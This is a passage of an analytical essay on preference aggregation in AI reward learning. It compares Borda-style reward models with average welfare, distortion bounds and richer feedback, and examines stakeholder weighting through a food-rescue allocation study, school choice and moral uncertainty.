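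The rule also has a political drawback, because with the speed and safety marks it would return the patients' full ranking whether their weight was 60% or 51%. The pharmacists would get their preferred order only where the patients shared it. The rule also sets only the order of the responses. Reinforcement learning depends on the gaps between rewards, so the developer would still have to choose those gaps.

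### From constructed cases to trained models

These theorems show that a reversal can happen, but not how often it does. For a single prompt, the linear model is less restrictive than the two-dimensional examples suggest. With a d-dimensional embedding, it can freely set the score differences among d + 1 responses unless their embeddings are affinely dependent, so 768 dimensions are enough for 769 responses. Developers rarely compare that many for one prompt. However, the same θ must score the responses to every prompt in the dataset, and those can easily outnumber the dimensions.

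Training a large reward model usually updates the embedding as well as the last layer, a case the linear theory doesn't cover. Hollender and Kraiczy conjecture that their negative results extend to transformers, the networks behind current language models.

A richer embedding can separate responses that a coarser one treats as identical, but it can also reveal majority cycles that no single score can fit. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* measures both effects on ratings of jokes, rankings of sushi and comparisons of chatbot replies, and finds that the total error is often lowest at an intermediate number of dimensions. A finer embedding can always reproduce the coarser one's scores, so its best possible fit can't be worse. The extra error must come from fitting the rewards or estimating the losses, so it isn't a good reason to prefer a coarse embedding.

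Nasipuri and colleagues ran the most direct test of unanimity. They used data from an experiment on democratic deliberation in which people in groups of five each ranked four statements written by a language model. They sampled 500 of these groups, embedded the 2,000 statements in 768 dimensions and fitted a linear Bradley–Terry reward. This reward reversed 2.24% of the pairs on which all five people agreed and 22.71% of the other majority preferences.

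The first figure is more informative, because free scores would have reversed no unanimous pairs, while even a perfect Borda ranking can overrule majorities. The researchers also fitted a linear reward by a different method, which gives each statement its own correction during fitting and penalises θ for pairs it would get wrong without the corrections. They then discarded the corrections, since unseen responses wouldn't have any. The remaining reward reversed only 0.44% of unanimous pairs and 1.72% of the others. The embedding could therefore represent most of the preferences that the Bradley–Terry fit reversed, so the loss matters as well as the size of the model.

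A reversal rate of about one in 45 is much less alarming than one might expect from the theorem, though it is high for pairs on which everyone agreed. The researchers used a small, fixed embedding and counted reversals on the same rankings they had used for fitting, so the rate for new responses could be higher. A developer with several labels per pair could count reversals for a full reward model on unanimous pairs held out from training.

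## Strength of preference and lost welfare

A reward model could match every unanimous preference and still leave people worse off on average, because a label records which response someone prefers but not how strongly. Siththaranjan and colleagues give the example of a hypothetical chatbot that helps American high-school students apply to college. Most of its users come from well-off families and would rather read about topics other than the Pell Grant, which helps low-income students pay for college. Their feedback trains the chatbot to mention the grant less. Most users benefit slightly, but some of the students who needed the grant never hear of it.

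Suppose 80% of users lose one unit of welfare from seeing the information about the grant and 20% gain ten. Showing it raises average welfare by 0.2 × 10 − 0.8 × 1 = 1.2 units. But only 20% of users prefer to see it, so showing it has the lower Borda score. Its fitted reward is 1.39 below the reward for leaving it out. If the chatbot initially mentioned the grant in half of its conversations, training at an optimisation strength of 5 would reduce that to about one in a thousand.

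Borda can depart from average welfare even when the majority prefers the answer with higher average welfare in every pair. Suppose the hospital's patients value answers A, B and C at 1, 0.5 and 0, the pharmacists value them at 0.8, 1 and 0.9, and the lawyers at 0.8, 0.9 and 1. With weights of 0.55, 0.25 and 0.20, the average values of A, B and C are 0.91, 0.705 and 0.425. Majorities also prefer A to B, A to C and B to C, but the Borda count picks B.

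### Percentiles instead of utilities

Siththaranjan and colleagues explain the difference with an identity. If z is the person giving the label and u(a,z) is how much that person values option a, then

Borda score of a = average over z of F_z(u(a,z))

where F_z(u) is the share of options that person z values below u, with ties counting one half. This follows from the definition of the score, since the chance that someone prefers a to a randomly drawn option is the share of options they value less than a. Expected utility averages u(a,z) itself. Borda first converts each person's utility into a percentile on that person's own list.

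If a low-income student ranks the grant first among the chatbot's ten possible topics, its percentile for that student is 95%, because it beats nine topics and ties with itself. The percentile is the same whether the grant gives the student ten units of utility or ten thousand. When someone's utilities follow a bell curve, an option gains 34 percentile points by rising from average to one standard deviation above average, but only about two by rising from two standard deviations above average to three.

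This cap protects everyone else from extreme tastes and exaggerated claims. Suppose 1% of users would gain 1,000 units from a chatbot that mocks weaker applicants, and everyone else would lose five. Mockery would raise average welfare by about five units, but it would get almost no support under Borda. However, the cap limits the influence of a taste for mockery and a need for money alike.

An option that one group urgently needs can still win if that group ranks enough other options between it and its rival. Suppose low-income students, with a weight of 0.2, rank the grant first of the ten topics and essay tips last, while the other students, with a weight of 0.8, rank essay tips one place above the grant. The grant gains 0.2 × 9 = 1.8 points over essay tips and loses 0.8, so it ranks higher. If those were the only two topics, the grant would lose by 0.8 to 0.2. How much a person's need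 affects the score therefore depends partly on which other options are listed.

### When comparisons are enough

Borda and expected utility agree under one fairly natural condition. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that the fitted rewards rank options by average utility if individuals' deviations from each option's average are independent across options, follow the same distribution for every option, and can differ from one another by small amounts. The chance that one option beats another then depends only on the gap between their averages, so an option with a higher average does better against every alternative.

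Annotators' mistakes might behave this way if the annotators are about equally likely to misjudge any response, but real disagreement usually doesn't. In the grant example, the leftovers are −2.2 for most students and 8.8 for the rest if the chatbot shows the information, and zero for everyone if it doesn't. The hospital's leftovers aren't independent either, because someone who values A highly is probably a patient and therefore ranks C last.

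Without such a condition, no method that uses only comparisons can always recover the order of the averages. If the low-income students gained three units instead of ten, showing the information would lower average welfare by 0.2, but every label would be the same. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove the general result for unlimited data. Noise in the labels doesn't remove the problem. Halpern and colleagues point out that even with only two responses, two populations can produce identical win rates but different average utilities, unless the chance of choosing a response rises linearly with its advantage.

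### Distortion

A rule that can't always find the best option might still reliably find a good one. Distortion measures how much welfare a rule can lose, as the worst-case ratio of the best achievable total welfare to the total welfare of the option the rule selects. If every student has one unit of welfare without the grant information, and showing it leaves 80% with nothing and 20% with eleven units, the average rises to 2.2, so leaving it out loses a factor of 2.2. If every student starts with ten units instead, and the gains and losses are the same, the averages are 11.2 with the information and 10 without it, and the factor is only 1.12. Because the ratio depends on where zero is, researchers usually restrict everyone's utilities to a common range such as 0 to 1.

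Alipour and Goyal (2026) note in *Utilitarian Distortion Under Probabilistic Voting* that Borda's distortion has no upper limit when people always choose the option they prefer. In the standard version of that setting, plurality has the best guarantee of any deterministic rule, even though it discards most of each ranking.

People's choices carry some information about strength of preference if they make more mistakes when they care less. In *Distortion of AI Alignment*, Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) assume that each person's choices follow a Bradley–Terry model based on that person's own utilities. The model multiplies the difference between two utilities by β, which measures how reliably people choose the option they value more. This β is unrelated to the optimisation strength that earlier sections also called β. Someone who values one option at 1 and another at 0 chooses the first 73%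 of the time at β = 1 and 99.3% of the time at β = 5.

We can put the grant example on this scale by starting every student at one unit and dividing by eleven. Low-income students then value showing the information at 1, the others value it at 0, and everyone values leaving it out at 0.09.

| β | Low-income students choosing to see it | Other students choosing to see it | All labels in favour |
|---|---|---|---|
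| 1 | 71% | 48% | 52% |
| 5 | 99% | 39% | 51% |
| 10 | 99.99% | 29% | 43% |
| No mistakes | 100% | 0% | 20% |

Noisier labels (lower β) give the better result here. The well-off majority hardly care which option is chosen, so at low β they choose almost at random and the low-income students decide the outcome. Once β passes about 5.5, the well-off students choose their slightly preferred option consistently enough to outweigh the low-income students.

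### The bounds

Noise reveals strength of preference only up to a point. Suppose β = 5, 32% of users value option a at 1 and every other option at 0, and the other 68% value a at 0 and every other option at 0.2. The minority's preference for a is five times as strong as the majority's preference against it, but it moves their choice probabilities only about twice as far from 50% (49 percentage points against 23). Every comparison therefore splits evenly across users. Option a is worth 0.32 on average and every other option 0.14, a ratio of 2.3, but the labels don't show which option is a.

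Gölz and colleagues use this construction to prove a limit on every rule. With one comparison per person and many options, no rule can guarantee a distortion below

(β/2) × (1 + e^−β) / (1 − e^−β)

which is 2.53 at β = 5. Maximal lotteries achieve exactly this, and so does Nash learning. The proof is short. For utilities u and v between 0 and 1, the chance of choosing the first over the second exceeds one half by at most 1.25u − 0.493v when β = 5. A maximal lottery wins at least half its comparisons with the welfare-maximising option, so 1.25 times the lottery's welfare must be at least 0.493 times the best achievable welfare. Dividing 1.25 by 0.493 gives 2.53.

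Borda does worse because its winner only has to beat the average opponent. The proof for Borda has to go through that average and loses the same factor twice, so Gölz and colleagues get the square of the expression above as their upper bound. They also show that for large β the true figure is at least about β. Alipour and Goyal's upper bound nearly matches that:

β × (1 + e^−β) / (1 − e^−β)

At β = 5 this is 5 × 1.0067 / 0.9933, or 5.07, so the Borda winner provides at least 19.7% of the best achievable average welfare.

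| β | Best possible rule | Borda, 2025 upper bound | Borda, 2026 upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.08 | 1.17 | 2.16 |
| 5 | 2.53 | 6.42 | 5.07 |
| 10 | 5.00 | 25.0 | 10.0 |

The newer bound is tighter only when β is above about 3.8. At β = 1, the 2025 bound is close to the best possible, so Borda can lose little welfare when labels are very noisy.

Copeland's rule has the same 2026 upper bound. Random dictatorship does much worse because its distortion grows in proportion to the number of options. This is a serious drawback for a rule whose appeal is that it gives every first choice its exact share.

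### What a worst case tells a designer

A bound of 5.07 guarantees at least 19.7% of the possible welfare for any mix of users, provided that the noise model is right, and a chatbot may deliver more. The bound is more useful for ruling methods out than for choosing between Borda and maximal lotteries on a particular task, because the two methods do worst on different populations. With the hospital's utilities above, the maximal lottery picks A and does better than Borda. If the patients instead valued B at 0.9 and the other two groups valued A at 0, nobody's ranking would change, but B would average 0.925 against A's 0.55, so Borda would do better.

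The Borda bounds also assume that training can move the policy anywhere, but developers usually keep it close to the starting model. Suppose again that β = 5, and that 97% of users value a at 0.2, b at 0 and c at 1, while the other 3% value b at 1 and a and c at 0. Most of the comparison data come from a source other than the starting model, and c appears in them 150 times as often as a or b. The starting model almost never produces c, so training can in effect choose only between a and b.

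People prefer a to b 71% of the time. But most comparisons in the data involve c, which b beats 3.6% of the time and a beats only 3.2% of the time, so b gets the higher reward. The chatbot learns to give b, which is worth 0.03 on average, instead of a, which is worth 0.19. Gölz and colleagues prove that such losses can grow exponentially with β, while Nash learning keeps its original guarantee.

The example depends on comparison data that look very different from the model's own output. Oko, Ulichney and colleagues focus on that mismatch in *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited* (2026), which analyses RLHF with clipped rewards and calls it "a decent utilitarian aligner" in its subtitle. A developer can reduce the mismatch by sampling the compared responses from the model about to be trained, but Gölz and colleagues leave open how large Borda's distortion can be in that case.

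Distortion also doesn't show who bears the loss. A factor of 1.2 could mean that everyone loses a little or that one group loses nearly everything. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) makes this distinction and looks for the causes of the loss for each participant or group instead of in aggregate.

*Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (Brodkey, Tamez and Roth, 2026) extends the guarantee to each group separately. The method needs one comparison per user and a list of groups, which may overlap, and it can give different groups different answers. With enough data, every group gets the same bound as the best possible rule, measured against the best fixed policy for that group. If nearly all of a group's members share a favourite that the policy is free to give them, the group's distortion approaches 1. A college chatbot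 that knew which students had low incomes could mention the grant only to them and raise average welfare by 2 units instead of 1.2.

One test of the method used people's ratings of four coffees. Training used one simulated comparison per person, and held-out ratings were used to measure welfare. The worst-served group had an average distortion of 1.08, compared with 1.28 under Nash learning. This means the group got about 93% of the welfare its best fixed policy would have given it, rather than 78%. Coffee is a mild test because the stakes are low.

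### Totals, equality and Nash welfare

Average welfare isn't the only possible goal. Halpern and colleagues compare a response worth 2 to everyone with one worth 3 to half the annotators and 1 to the rest. Both average 2, but the first has higher Nash welfare, which is the product of people's utilities, and is also better for the worst-off person. *Provable Multi-Party Reinforcement Learning with Diverse Human Feedback* (Zhong, Deng and colleagues, 2024) places these goals on a single scale of increasing concern for the badly off, from total welfare through Nash welfare to the welfare of the worst-off person.

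The goals require different information. The table shows the results of applying them to the grant example from two starting points. Each cell gives the figure without the grant information, then with it. Nash welfare appears as a geometric mean.

| Goal | Everyone starts at 5 | Low-income students start at 2, others at 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Average | 5.0, then 6.2 | 4.4, then 5.6 |
| Nash | 5.0, then 5.2 | 4.2, then 5.0 |
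| Average minus half the standard deviation | 5.0, then 4.0 | 3.8, then 4.0 |
| Worst-off | 5.0, then 4.0 | 2.0, then 4.0 |

The average rises by 1.2 in both columns, so someone who cares only about the total needs to know only what people gain and lose. The two egalitarian goals in the last rows give opposite results depending on how well off the low-income students were to begin with. Comparisons between responses cannot reveal this starting level, because adding the same amount to all of one person's utilities leaves that person's choices unchanged.

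### Asking for more than one comparison

*Linear Social Choice with Few Queries* (Ge, Halpern and colleagues, 2026) shows that a developer can find the response with the highest total welfare by asking each person for one comparison. The result assumes that each person's utility is a weight vector times the response's embedding, as in the linear models of the previous section, that every weight vector has length 1, and that the developer can ask about any direction in the embedding. Each answer identifies a direction the person prefers. If the questions cover all directions evenly, the average of these preferred directions points the same way as the average weight vector.

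With only one comparison per person, we can't tell how much people differ. Suppose half the users in one population want more technical detail, half want less, and nobody cares about length. In a second population, half want longer answers, half want shorter ones, and nobody cares about detail. Every comparison ties in both populations, but a very detailed answer of ordinary length would split the first and leave the second indifferent.

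Asking each person a second question distinguishes the two cases. The developer offers a more detailed answer twice, once against a slightly shorter answer and once against a slightly longer one. In the first population, each person picks the more detailed answer both times or neither time, while in the second, everyone picks it exactly once. Ge and colleagues prove that two comparisons per person are enough to identify the whole distribution of weight vectors, so a developer can take inequality into account or approximate Nash welfare. One comparison per person is also enough if people say whether their preference is strong, and many preference datasets already collect such grades. A developer who discards the grades, or the record of which labels came from the same person, loses this information.

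Asking for the best of three responses also helps. *Learning Correlated Reward Models* (2025) assumes that utilities follow a joint bell curve and proves that their correlations can be learned from best-of-three choices but not from pairwise data. Suppose three responses have the same average utility, so every pair ties. If people's utilities for them are unrelated, each is the best of the three a third of the time. If everyone who likes the first also likes the second about equally, the third is best half the time. In the second case, a developer choosing two responses to offer users would know to include the third.

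The time a person takes to choose gives some evidence of how strong their preference is, and it can be recorded with each label without asking them anything more. *Enhancing Preference-based Linear Bandits via Human Response Time* (2024) gives the example of shoppers, who tend to skip a product quickly when they strongly want to skip it. *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Echenique, Fallah and colleagues, 2026) uses response times to estimate average utility. In its model, a person accumulates evidence for one response or the other until it reaches a threshold, and then answers. The evidence moves randomly but drifts towards the preferred response at a speed equal to the difference in utility. If we ignore the times, the choices follow the Bradley–Terry model.

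The estimate adds up the choices for and against a response, giving faster choices more weight. With a threshold of 1, a choice made in 0.25 time units counts as 3, one made in 0.5 counts as 1, and one made in 2 counts as almost nothing. Echenique and colleagues prove that the expected value of the weighted average equals the true average utility difference, whatever the mix of people, even if each person is anonymous and answers only once. On simulated data and on a dataset of choices between smaller, earlier rewards and larger, later ones, their estimate kept improving with more data, while an estimate from choices alone levelled off at the wrong value.

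This works only if everyone shares the same threshold. A careful annotator who waits for more evidence would look like one who hardly cares, and so would a slow reader unless the developer corrected for reading time. Annotators who knew about the weighting could also gain influence by clicking fast. Standard datasets for language models don't yet record response times, so nobody has tested the method at that scale.

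| Evidence from each person | Total welfare | Egalitarian and Nash welfare |
|---|---|---|
| One comparison, linear model | Yes | No |
| Two comparisons or one graded comparison, linear model | Yes | Yes, with the model fixing each person's zero |
| Best of three, bell-curve model | Yes, on the model's scale | Only after someone fixes each person's zero |
| One comparison and its response time | Yes, with a shared threshold | No, since the method estimates only the average |

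### Comparing one person's units with another's

Many economists would object that strengths of preference can't be compared between people. The grant example assumes that each of a low-income student's ten units is the same size as a well-off student's one unit. If each low-income student's unit counted for less than 0.4 of a well-off student's, showing the information would lower the total, even though everyone would still make the same choices.

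The objection is right that choices alone don't settle the exchange rate. Each method above gets it from an assumption. Gölz and colleagues give everyone the same utility range and the same β. Ge and colleagues give every weight vector the same length, so a student can care little about grants only by caring more about something else. Echenique and colleagues rely on the common threshold. They present comparability as a way out of Arrow's theorem, citing a 1977 result by d'Aspremont and Gevers that a utilitarian rule becomes possible once utilities are comparable to some degree. This result explains what comparability would achieve but doesn't show that response times provide it.

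*The Sign Estimator* (2025) defends adding up utilities because it follows from widely accepted axioms, but acknowledges that the utilitarian theorem concerns gambles, while its own utilities describe outcomes that are certain. Such axioms can justify a sum without showing how to measure two people's utilities in the same unit.

Nash welfare avoids part of the problem. Zhong and colleagues subtract each party's lowest possible utility before multiplying, so the result doesn't depend on the scale or zero point of anyone's utilities. Their method requires knowing which party gave each label, and the lowest utility depends on the available options. In the two-option grant example, each option is the worst one for some party, so both products are zero and the options tie. Avoiding the tie would require a third option, such as a one-line mention of the grant.

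Rankings also require comparisons between people, because the Borda count treats one place on my list as equal to one place on yours. This convention is easy to apply and makes it hard for people to exaggerate how much they care, which helps when the parties distrust each other. But it is a poor guide when there is good outside evidence about what is at stake. Losing the money for college clearly matters more than skimming an irrelevant paragraph, and we can judge that without a general theory of how to compare utilities. A developer who accepts this could keep the ordinary comparisons and change the stakeholder weights instead. With only the two options, the grant information wins once each low-income student's vote counts more than four times as much as anyone else's.

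## Who gets weight, and on what grounds

A developer who raises the weight of low-income students has to defend the change to everyone whose share it reduces. *WeBuildAI* (Lee, Kusbit and colleagues, 2019) left the choice of stakeholder weights to people with a stake in the algorithm, who also voted.

### Sharing out surplus food

412 Food Rescue, a nonprofit in Pittsburgh, collects nearly expired food from shops, schools and caterers. Its dispatchers match each donation to a recipient organisation, such as a food pantry or a shelter, and volunteers drive it there. Dispatchers could have more than 100 donations to place on a busy day, and they often chose a recipient that was convenient or had received food recently. As a result, 20% of recipient organisations got 70% of the donations. The nonprofit wanted an algorithm that would distribute food more fairly. But many donors are in wealthier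 areas, so reaching poorer neighbourhoods could mean longer drives.

Lee and colleagues started with 23 participants: three employees, eight people from recipient organisations, six volunteers (counting a couple who took part together as one) and six donors. Each participant compared 40 to 50 pairs of invented recipients, which differed in travel time, local poverty, number of clients, weeks since the last donation and a few other factors. From the answers, the researchers fitted a vector β_i for each person i, which serves as that person's objective weight vector. A recipient with features x scores β_i · x. The fitting method resembles Bradley–Terry but uses a normal curve instead of a logistic one.

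Fifteen people also wrote their own scoring rule, then chose whether that rule or their learned model should represent them. Ten chose the learned model. On 50 new comparisons, the learned models matched their owners' choices 83% of the time on average, and the written rules 78%.

A person's written rule and the model learned from their comparisons sometimes reflected different preferences. One employee's written rule favoured poor neighbourhoods, but the comparisons made her think of daily operations, and the model learned from her answers favoured short drives. She kept the learned model. A manager at a recipient organisation kept his written rule, although it matched only 76% of his answers and the learned model matched 90%. He thought a policy should follow from principles, and he didn't trust his case-by-case answers.

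When a donation comes in, all 23 models rank the eligible recipients and the system adds up each recipient's weighted Borda points. A dispatcher sees the top twelve and makes the final choice.

### Forty-six votes for the staff

All but one participant thought a group's weight should depend on its role. The table compares the average of the weights they proposed with two simpler schemes.

| | Employees | Recipients | Volunteers | Donors |
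|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every participant equal | 13% | 35% | 26% | 26% |
| Every group equal | 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% |
| Participants' average | 46% | 24% | 19% | 11% |
| Votes per person under that average, out of 100 | 15.3 | 3.0 | 3.2 | 1.8 |

Thirteen of the 15 participants gave the employees the most weight, because they run the operation and know the whole system best. Fourteen, including the donors themselves, put the donors last or joint last, since a donor's part ends when the food leaves the building. Recipients and volunteers received similar weights, the recipients because they have to accept the food and the volunteers because they deal with both donors and recipients. Although the participants had an equal say in setting the weights, each employee's model ended up with about five times the weight of a recipient's and eight times the weight of a donor's.

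Lee and colleagues then ran the algorithm on 1,760 past donations, with 380 eligible recipients.

| | Dispatchers' choices | Weighted Borda |
|---|---|---|
| Gini index of donations (0 is equal, 100 is most unequal) | 68 | 42 |
| Share going to the half of recipients that got least | about 5% | about 20% |
| Median poverty rate in the recipient's area | 18.3% | 21.6% |
| Median household income in the recipient's area | $42,255 | $40,275 |
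| Median distance | 6.15 miles | 5.5 miles |

Equality alone would be easy to achieve, since choosing recipients at random gave a Gini index of 32. The algorithm also sent food to poorer areas and shortened the drives, which is more impressive, although the simulation included only some of the constraints dispatchers face. The results don't show what the weights contributed, because the researchers didn't repeat the simulation with other weights. All four groups' average models scored nearby and needier recipients higher, so equal weights might have done almost as well.

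The clients who eat the food had no vote. Lee and colleagues explain that clients usually don't know where the food comes from, and that the nonprofit had no contact details for them. Staff at the recipient organisations spoke for them. These staff know their clients, but a pantry manager must also consider storage and opening hours. Of the 16 participants who completed an optional survey, 14 had at least a bachelor's degree, and all but one of the participants were white. The researchers planned to include clients in a later version. Conitzer and colleagues note that small children and animals may need others to represent them, but most of these clients could have answered for themselves if someone had reached them.

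### Why the models vote by Borda

*Statistical Foundations of Virtual Democracy* (Kahng, Lee and colleagues, 2019), by members of the same team, explains their choice of voting rule. Virtual democracy predicts how people would vote on each new decision instead of asking them. Because the predictions contain errors, the researchers wanted a rule that usually gives the same result on predicted rankings as on true ones.

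They describe the errors with the Mallows model, in which the probability of a predicted ranking is proportional to φ^d, where d is the number of pairs the prediction puts in the wrong order and φ, between 0 and 1, measures how noisy the predictions are. At φ = 0.5, a prediction correctly orders two neighbouring options two thirds of the time, and the first and tenth options 99% of the time.

Their theorem concerns two options x and y whose true Borda scores, averaged over n voters, differ by a wide enough margin. The chance that the predicted rankings put them in the right order is then at least

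1 − ε^n

for any small ε chosen in advance. The margin depends on ε and on the accuracy of the predictions. It also grows roughly in proportion to κ, the number of places separating the options on which that accuracy was measured. An error usually moves an option only a few places and so changes its score by only a few points. For the average to shift a long way, many voters' predictions would have to be badly wrong in the same direction.

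Rules based on pairwise majorities lack this protection, because a small error can reverse a voter's predicted preference between two neighbouring options. Suppose there are ten recipients, 60% of voters rank x first and y second, and 40% rank y first and x last. With φ = 0.5, a third of the predictions for the larger group put y above x, while hardly any for the smaller group put x above y. The share preferring x falls from 60% to 40% in the predictions, so y wins the majority vote, and adding voters makes this mistake more certain. Kahng and colleagues prove that any rule that follows the majority order whenever the majorities are consistent can fail in this way.

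The Borda count avoids the mistake here only in the sense that the predicted winner matches the true Borda winner. With the true rankings, y already leads x by 8.4 points to 5.4, so someone who thinks x should win because 60% prefer it would be just as unhappy with perfect predictions. The theorem gives a reason to expect noisy predictions to preserve the Borda winner, but choosing the winner by Borda count needs a separate justification.

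The theorem also assumes that voters' errors are independent and equally large, but the learned models' accuracy ranged from 56% to 94%. The models may also share errors, because they all used the same factors, which the researchers had limited to those with reliable data. If most participants cared about something outside that list, adding more participants wouldn't correct the omission. Unequal weights also make averaging less effective. With 46% of the vote on three models, independent errors average out about as well as they would among 12 equal voters, rather than 23.

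Majority rules do not always do worse in practice. *A Quantitative and Qualitative Analysis of the Robustness of (Real-World) Election Winners* (2022) compared five rules in simulated elections with 10 candidates and 100 voters. When the votes clustered around one shared ranking, Copeland's rule and the Borda count were the most robust and plurality was the least. Copeland's rule is one of the rules that can fail according to the 2019 theorem, so the failures need a particular pattern of disagreement.

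Lee and colleagues add that strategic answers are unlikely to benefit the people who give them, since each model votes on many unpredictable donations. This seems too optimistic, because a pantry's size and neighbourhood stay the same from one donation to the next. The manager of a large pantry could therefore gain by always favouring large recipients.

### Heads, groups and stakes

One vote per person is the easiest weighting to defend, but someone still has to decide who votes. With equal votes, the eight recipient representatives would have had 35% of the total, because the researchers included only eight. If all 380 eligible recipient organisations had voted alongside the other 15 participants, they would have had 96%. Giving each organisation one vote also ignores how many people it serves. One participant's food pantry served 500 clients a month and another's after-school programme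 served 20, so each client of the programme would have had 25 times the say of a client of the pantry.

Giving each group an equal vote keeps a large group from outvoting a small one. The three employees would have kept a quarter of the vote however many recipients joined. But whoever defines the groups then controls the weights. If the organisers had counted food pantries and other recipients as separate groups, there would have been five groups with 20% each, and the recipients' total would have risen from 25% to 40%. The near-duplicate problem therefore applies to groups of voters as well as to options.

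Another common view is that people should have more say when a decision affects them more. This fits the college grant case, where a few students had much more to lose than everyone else, and it would give food pantry clients the most say. But a person's stake varies by question. A volunteer has a large stake in how far they drive and almost none in which of two equally distant pantries gets the bread. A stakeholder weight multiplies the whole ranking, so giving volunteers extra weight for their long drives also gives them more say over whose need is greatest.

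The organisers could avoid this by giving each question its own weights. In *AI of the People, by the People, for the People*, Bachmann, Boehmer and colleagues (2026) similarly argue that the groups' weights may need to change at each stage of building an AI system, from the decision to build it through data collection to training. They argue that people should set these weights democratically, for instance through a deliberative council with expert advisers. Someone still has to decide who sits on the council, and its members would face the same choice between counting heads, groups and stakes.

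### Knowledge and responsibility

Expertise is a good reason for extra weight when the question has a correct answer. Suppose a pharmacist judges whether two drugs interact and is right 80% of the time, while each patient is right 60% of the time, and their errors are independent. The odds of being right are 4 to 1 for the pharmacist and 1.5 to 1 for each patient. Independent odds multiply, so four patients who all disagree with the pharmacist have combined odds of about 5 to 1 and should prevail, but three should not. The pharmacist should therefore get about 3.4 times as much weight as each patient, but not all the weight.

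*Aggregating Information by Voting* reaches a related conclusion for elections in which voters try to identify the better of two policies. Turnout can be optimal even when the least informed people who choose to vote have below-average expertise, so knowing less than average isn't enough reason to exclude someone.

Expertise is a much weaker reason for extra weight when the question is which outcomes to prefer. The pharmacists know how often a quick answer leads to a dangerous combination of drugs, but they have no special knowledge of how much delay a patient should accept to avoid it. A Borda ranking mixes the two judgments, so giving the pharmacists extra weight for their knowledge of the risk also gives extra weight to their opinion about the delay.

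The food-rescue employees had the broadest knowledge of the operation, but their own choices had produced the uneven distribution. Those choices relied partly on memory and convenience, so a model built from their considered answers might do better. The employees also misjudged other people's preferences. One, for example, had assumed that volunteers cared mostly about travel time, but learned from the volunteers' models that many didn't.

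Responsibility is a separate reason to give the employees more weight. They have to find a driver for every donation and deal with the consequences if nobody takes it, so it would be odd to give them no more say than a donor who has already handed over the food. But a larger share of the vote isn't the only way to recognise this. The employees have 46% of the weight in the ranking, and they also make the final decision, because the dispatcher picks from the top twelve. The power to reject unworkable matches would suit their responsibility better than extra votes on how to weigh poverty against distance.

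Weighting stakeholders by responsibility can also justify whatever power already exists, because the organisation that controls a system is responsible for it and would gain more control as a result. On this ground alone, a company that builds a language model would have the largest say in how it behaves, and users in other countries, who can't vote for the company's regulators, would have very little. I would therefore be wary of any scheme that assigns weight mainly by responsibility.

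### When the options are the problem

All these schemes adjust how much a ranking counts. Robertson and Salehi (2020), in *What If I Don't Like Any Of The Choices?*, argue that ranking a fixed list is often too narrow a form of participation. Their example is San Francisco, where parents could rank any of the district's 72 elementary schools and an algorithm matched children to places. The district introduced the system in 2011, hoping for fairer access and more diverse classrooms. The system made segregation worse, and in 2018 the district voted to redesign it.

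Researching 72 schools takes time that many families don't have. A parent without a car can't realistically choose a distant school with no bus route. An advisory council of African American parents wanted good programmes in their own neighbourhoods, but nobody could express that by ranking existing schools. Even if every child had got their first choice, the schools would have remained heavily segregated.

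San Francisco's school district gave extra priority to children from the neighbourhoods with the lowest-performing schools. Most eligible children got their first choice, but many still went to under-served schools. The district used a matching algorithm rather than a Borda count, but under either method extra weight does little for someone who doesn't really want any of the options they ranked.

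Robertson and Salehi accept that collecting preferences can build trust when participants have similar power and resources, and cite the food-rescue project as an example. In most allocation systems, as Shirali, Finocchiaro and Abebe (2024) point out in *Participatory Objective Design via Preference Elicitation*, the designer sets the objective and participants only report which items they prefer. The food-rescue participants instead decided how much each factor should matter and how much each group should count. But they could only choose among existing recipients, so a client who wanted a new pantry closer to home couldn't have asked for one.

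One remedy is to expand the list of options. Robertson and Salehi suggest public deliberation and asking families for their priorities instead of rankings of schools. Procaccia (2026), in *Social Choice and AI*, describes generative social choice, in which a language model writes new statements designed to satisfy a group and predicts how satisfied each member would be. For reward models, Conitzer and colleagues mention that evaluators could write the response they would prefer. At present, an annotator who dislikes both responses can only mark the less bad one, and the label looks the same as if they had strongly approved of it.

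### Credence as a weight

Weights can also represent a decision-maker's uncertainty about which moral theory is right. In *Moral Uncertainty*, MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord (2020) treat the theories as voters and weight each one by the decision-maker's credence in it, meaning how likely they think it is to be true. Under each theory, an option's score is the number of options ranked below it minus the number ranked above it. The option's total is the sum of these scores, each multiplied by the credence in that theory. Without ties, this gives the same order as ordinary weighted Borda points.

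In one of their cases, a judge is almost certain that a murder suspect is innocent, but a crowd outside will riot and kill several people if she acquits him. She can convict (A), call for a retrial (B) or acquit (C). She has 35% credence in a utilitarian theory that ranks these A, B, C, 34% in a common-sense morality that ranks them B, C, A, and 31% in a deontological theory that ranks them C, B, A. These rankings match those of the hospital's patients, pharmacists and lawyers. If she followed the theory she finds most credible, she would convict. The weighted Borda count picks the retrial, with 1.34 points against 0.96 for acquittal and 0.70 for conviction.

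The retrial is also the Condorcet winner, so this case doesn't favour Borda over majority methods. To argue for Borda over those methods, MacAskill and colleagues consider someone who changes her mind. A military commander has four options and divides her credence among five theories. A method that picks the option with the smallest worst defeat chooses D. She then hears good arguments for a theory that ranks the options C, D, B, A, and raises her credence in it from one sixteenth to one quarter. The method now chooses B, which that theory ranks below D. Under the Borda count, the same change moves the choice from A, the theory's worst option, to D, its second best. Every rule that always elects a Condorcet winner can switch to an option that a theory ranks lower when credence in that theory rises. This is tolerable in an election, but it is odd when one person is deciding what to do in light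 of her own credences.

Weighting theories by credence also avoids two familiar problems. Strategic voting is not a concern, because the person deciding already knows how each theory ranks the options. Splitting a theory into two versions doesn't increase its total weight, because the versions have to share its credence.

Duplicate options are still a problem. In another case, a manager is choosing among a single mother with no other prospect of work (A), a well-qualified graduate from a privileged background (B) and a young man from a poor background who has other offers (C). The manager has 30% credence in a view that ranks them A, B, C, 30% in one that ranks them B, C, A, and 40% in one that ranks them C, A, B.

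| | A | B | C | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three applicants | 0 | −0.20 | 0.20 | C |
| A second, equivalent graduate applies | 0.40 | −0.20 each | 0 | A |
| The two graduates share one option's measure | 0 | −0.20 each | 0.20 | C |

MacAskill replies with the measure over options mentioned earlier, which works like a comparison weight and lets the two graduates share one option's measure. But the graduates are different people, and someone has to decide to count them as one option.

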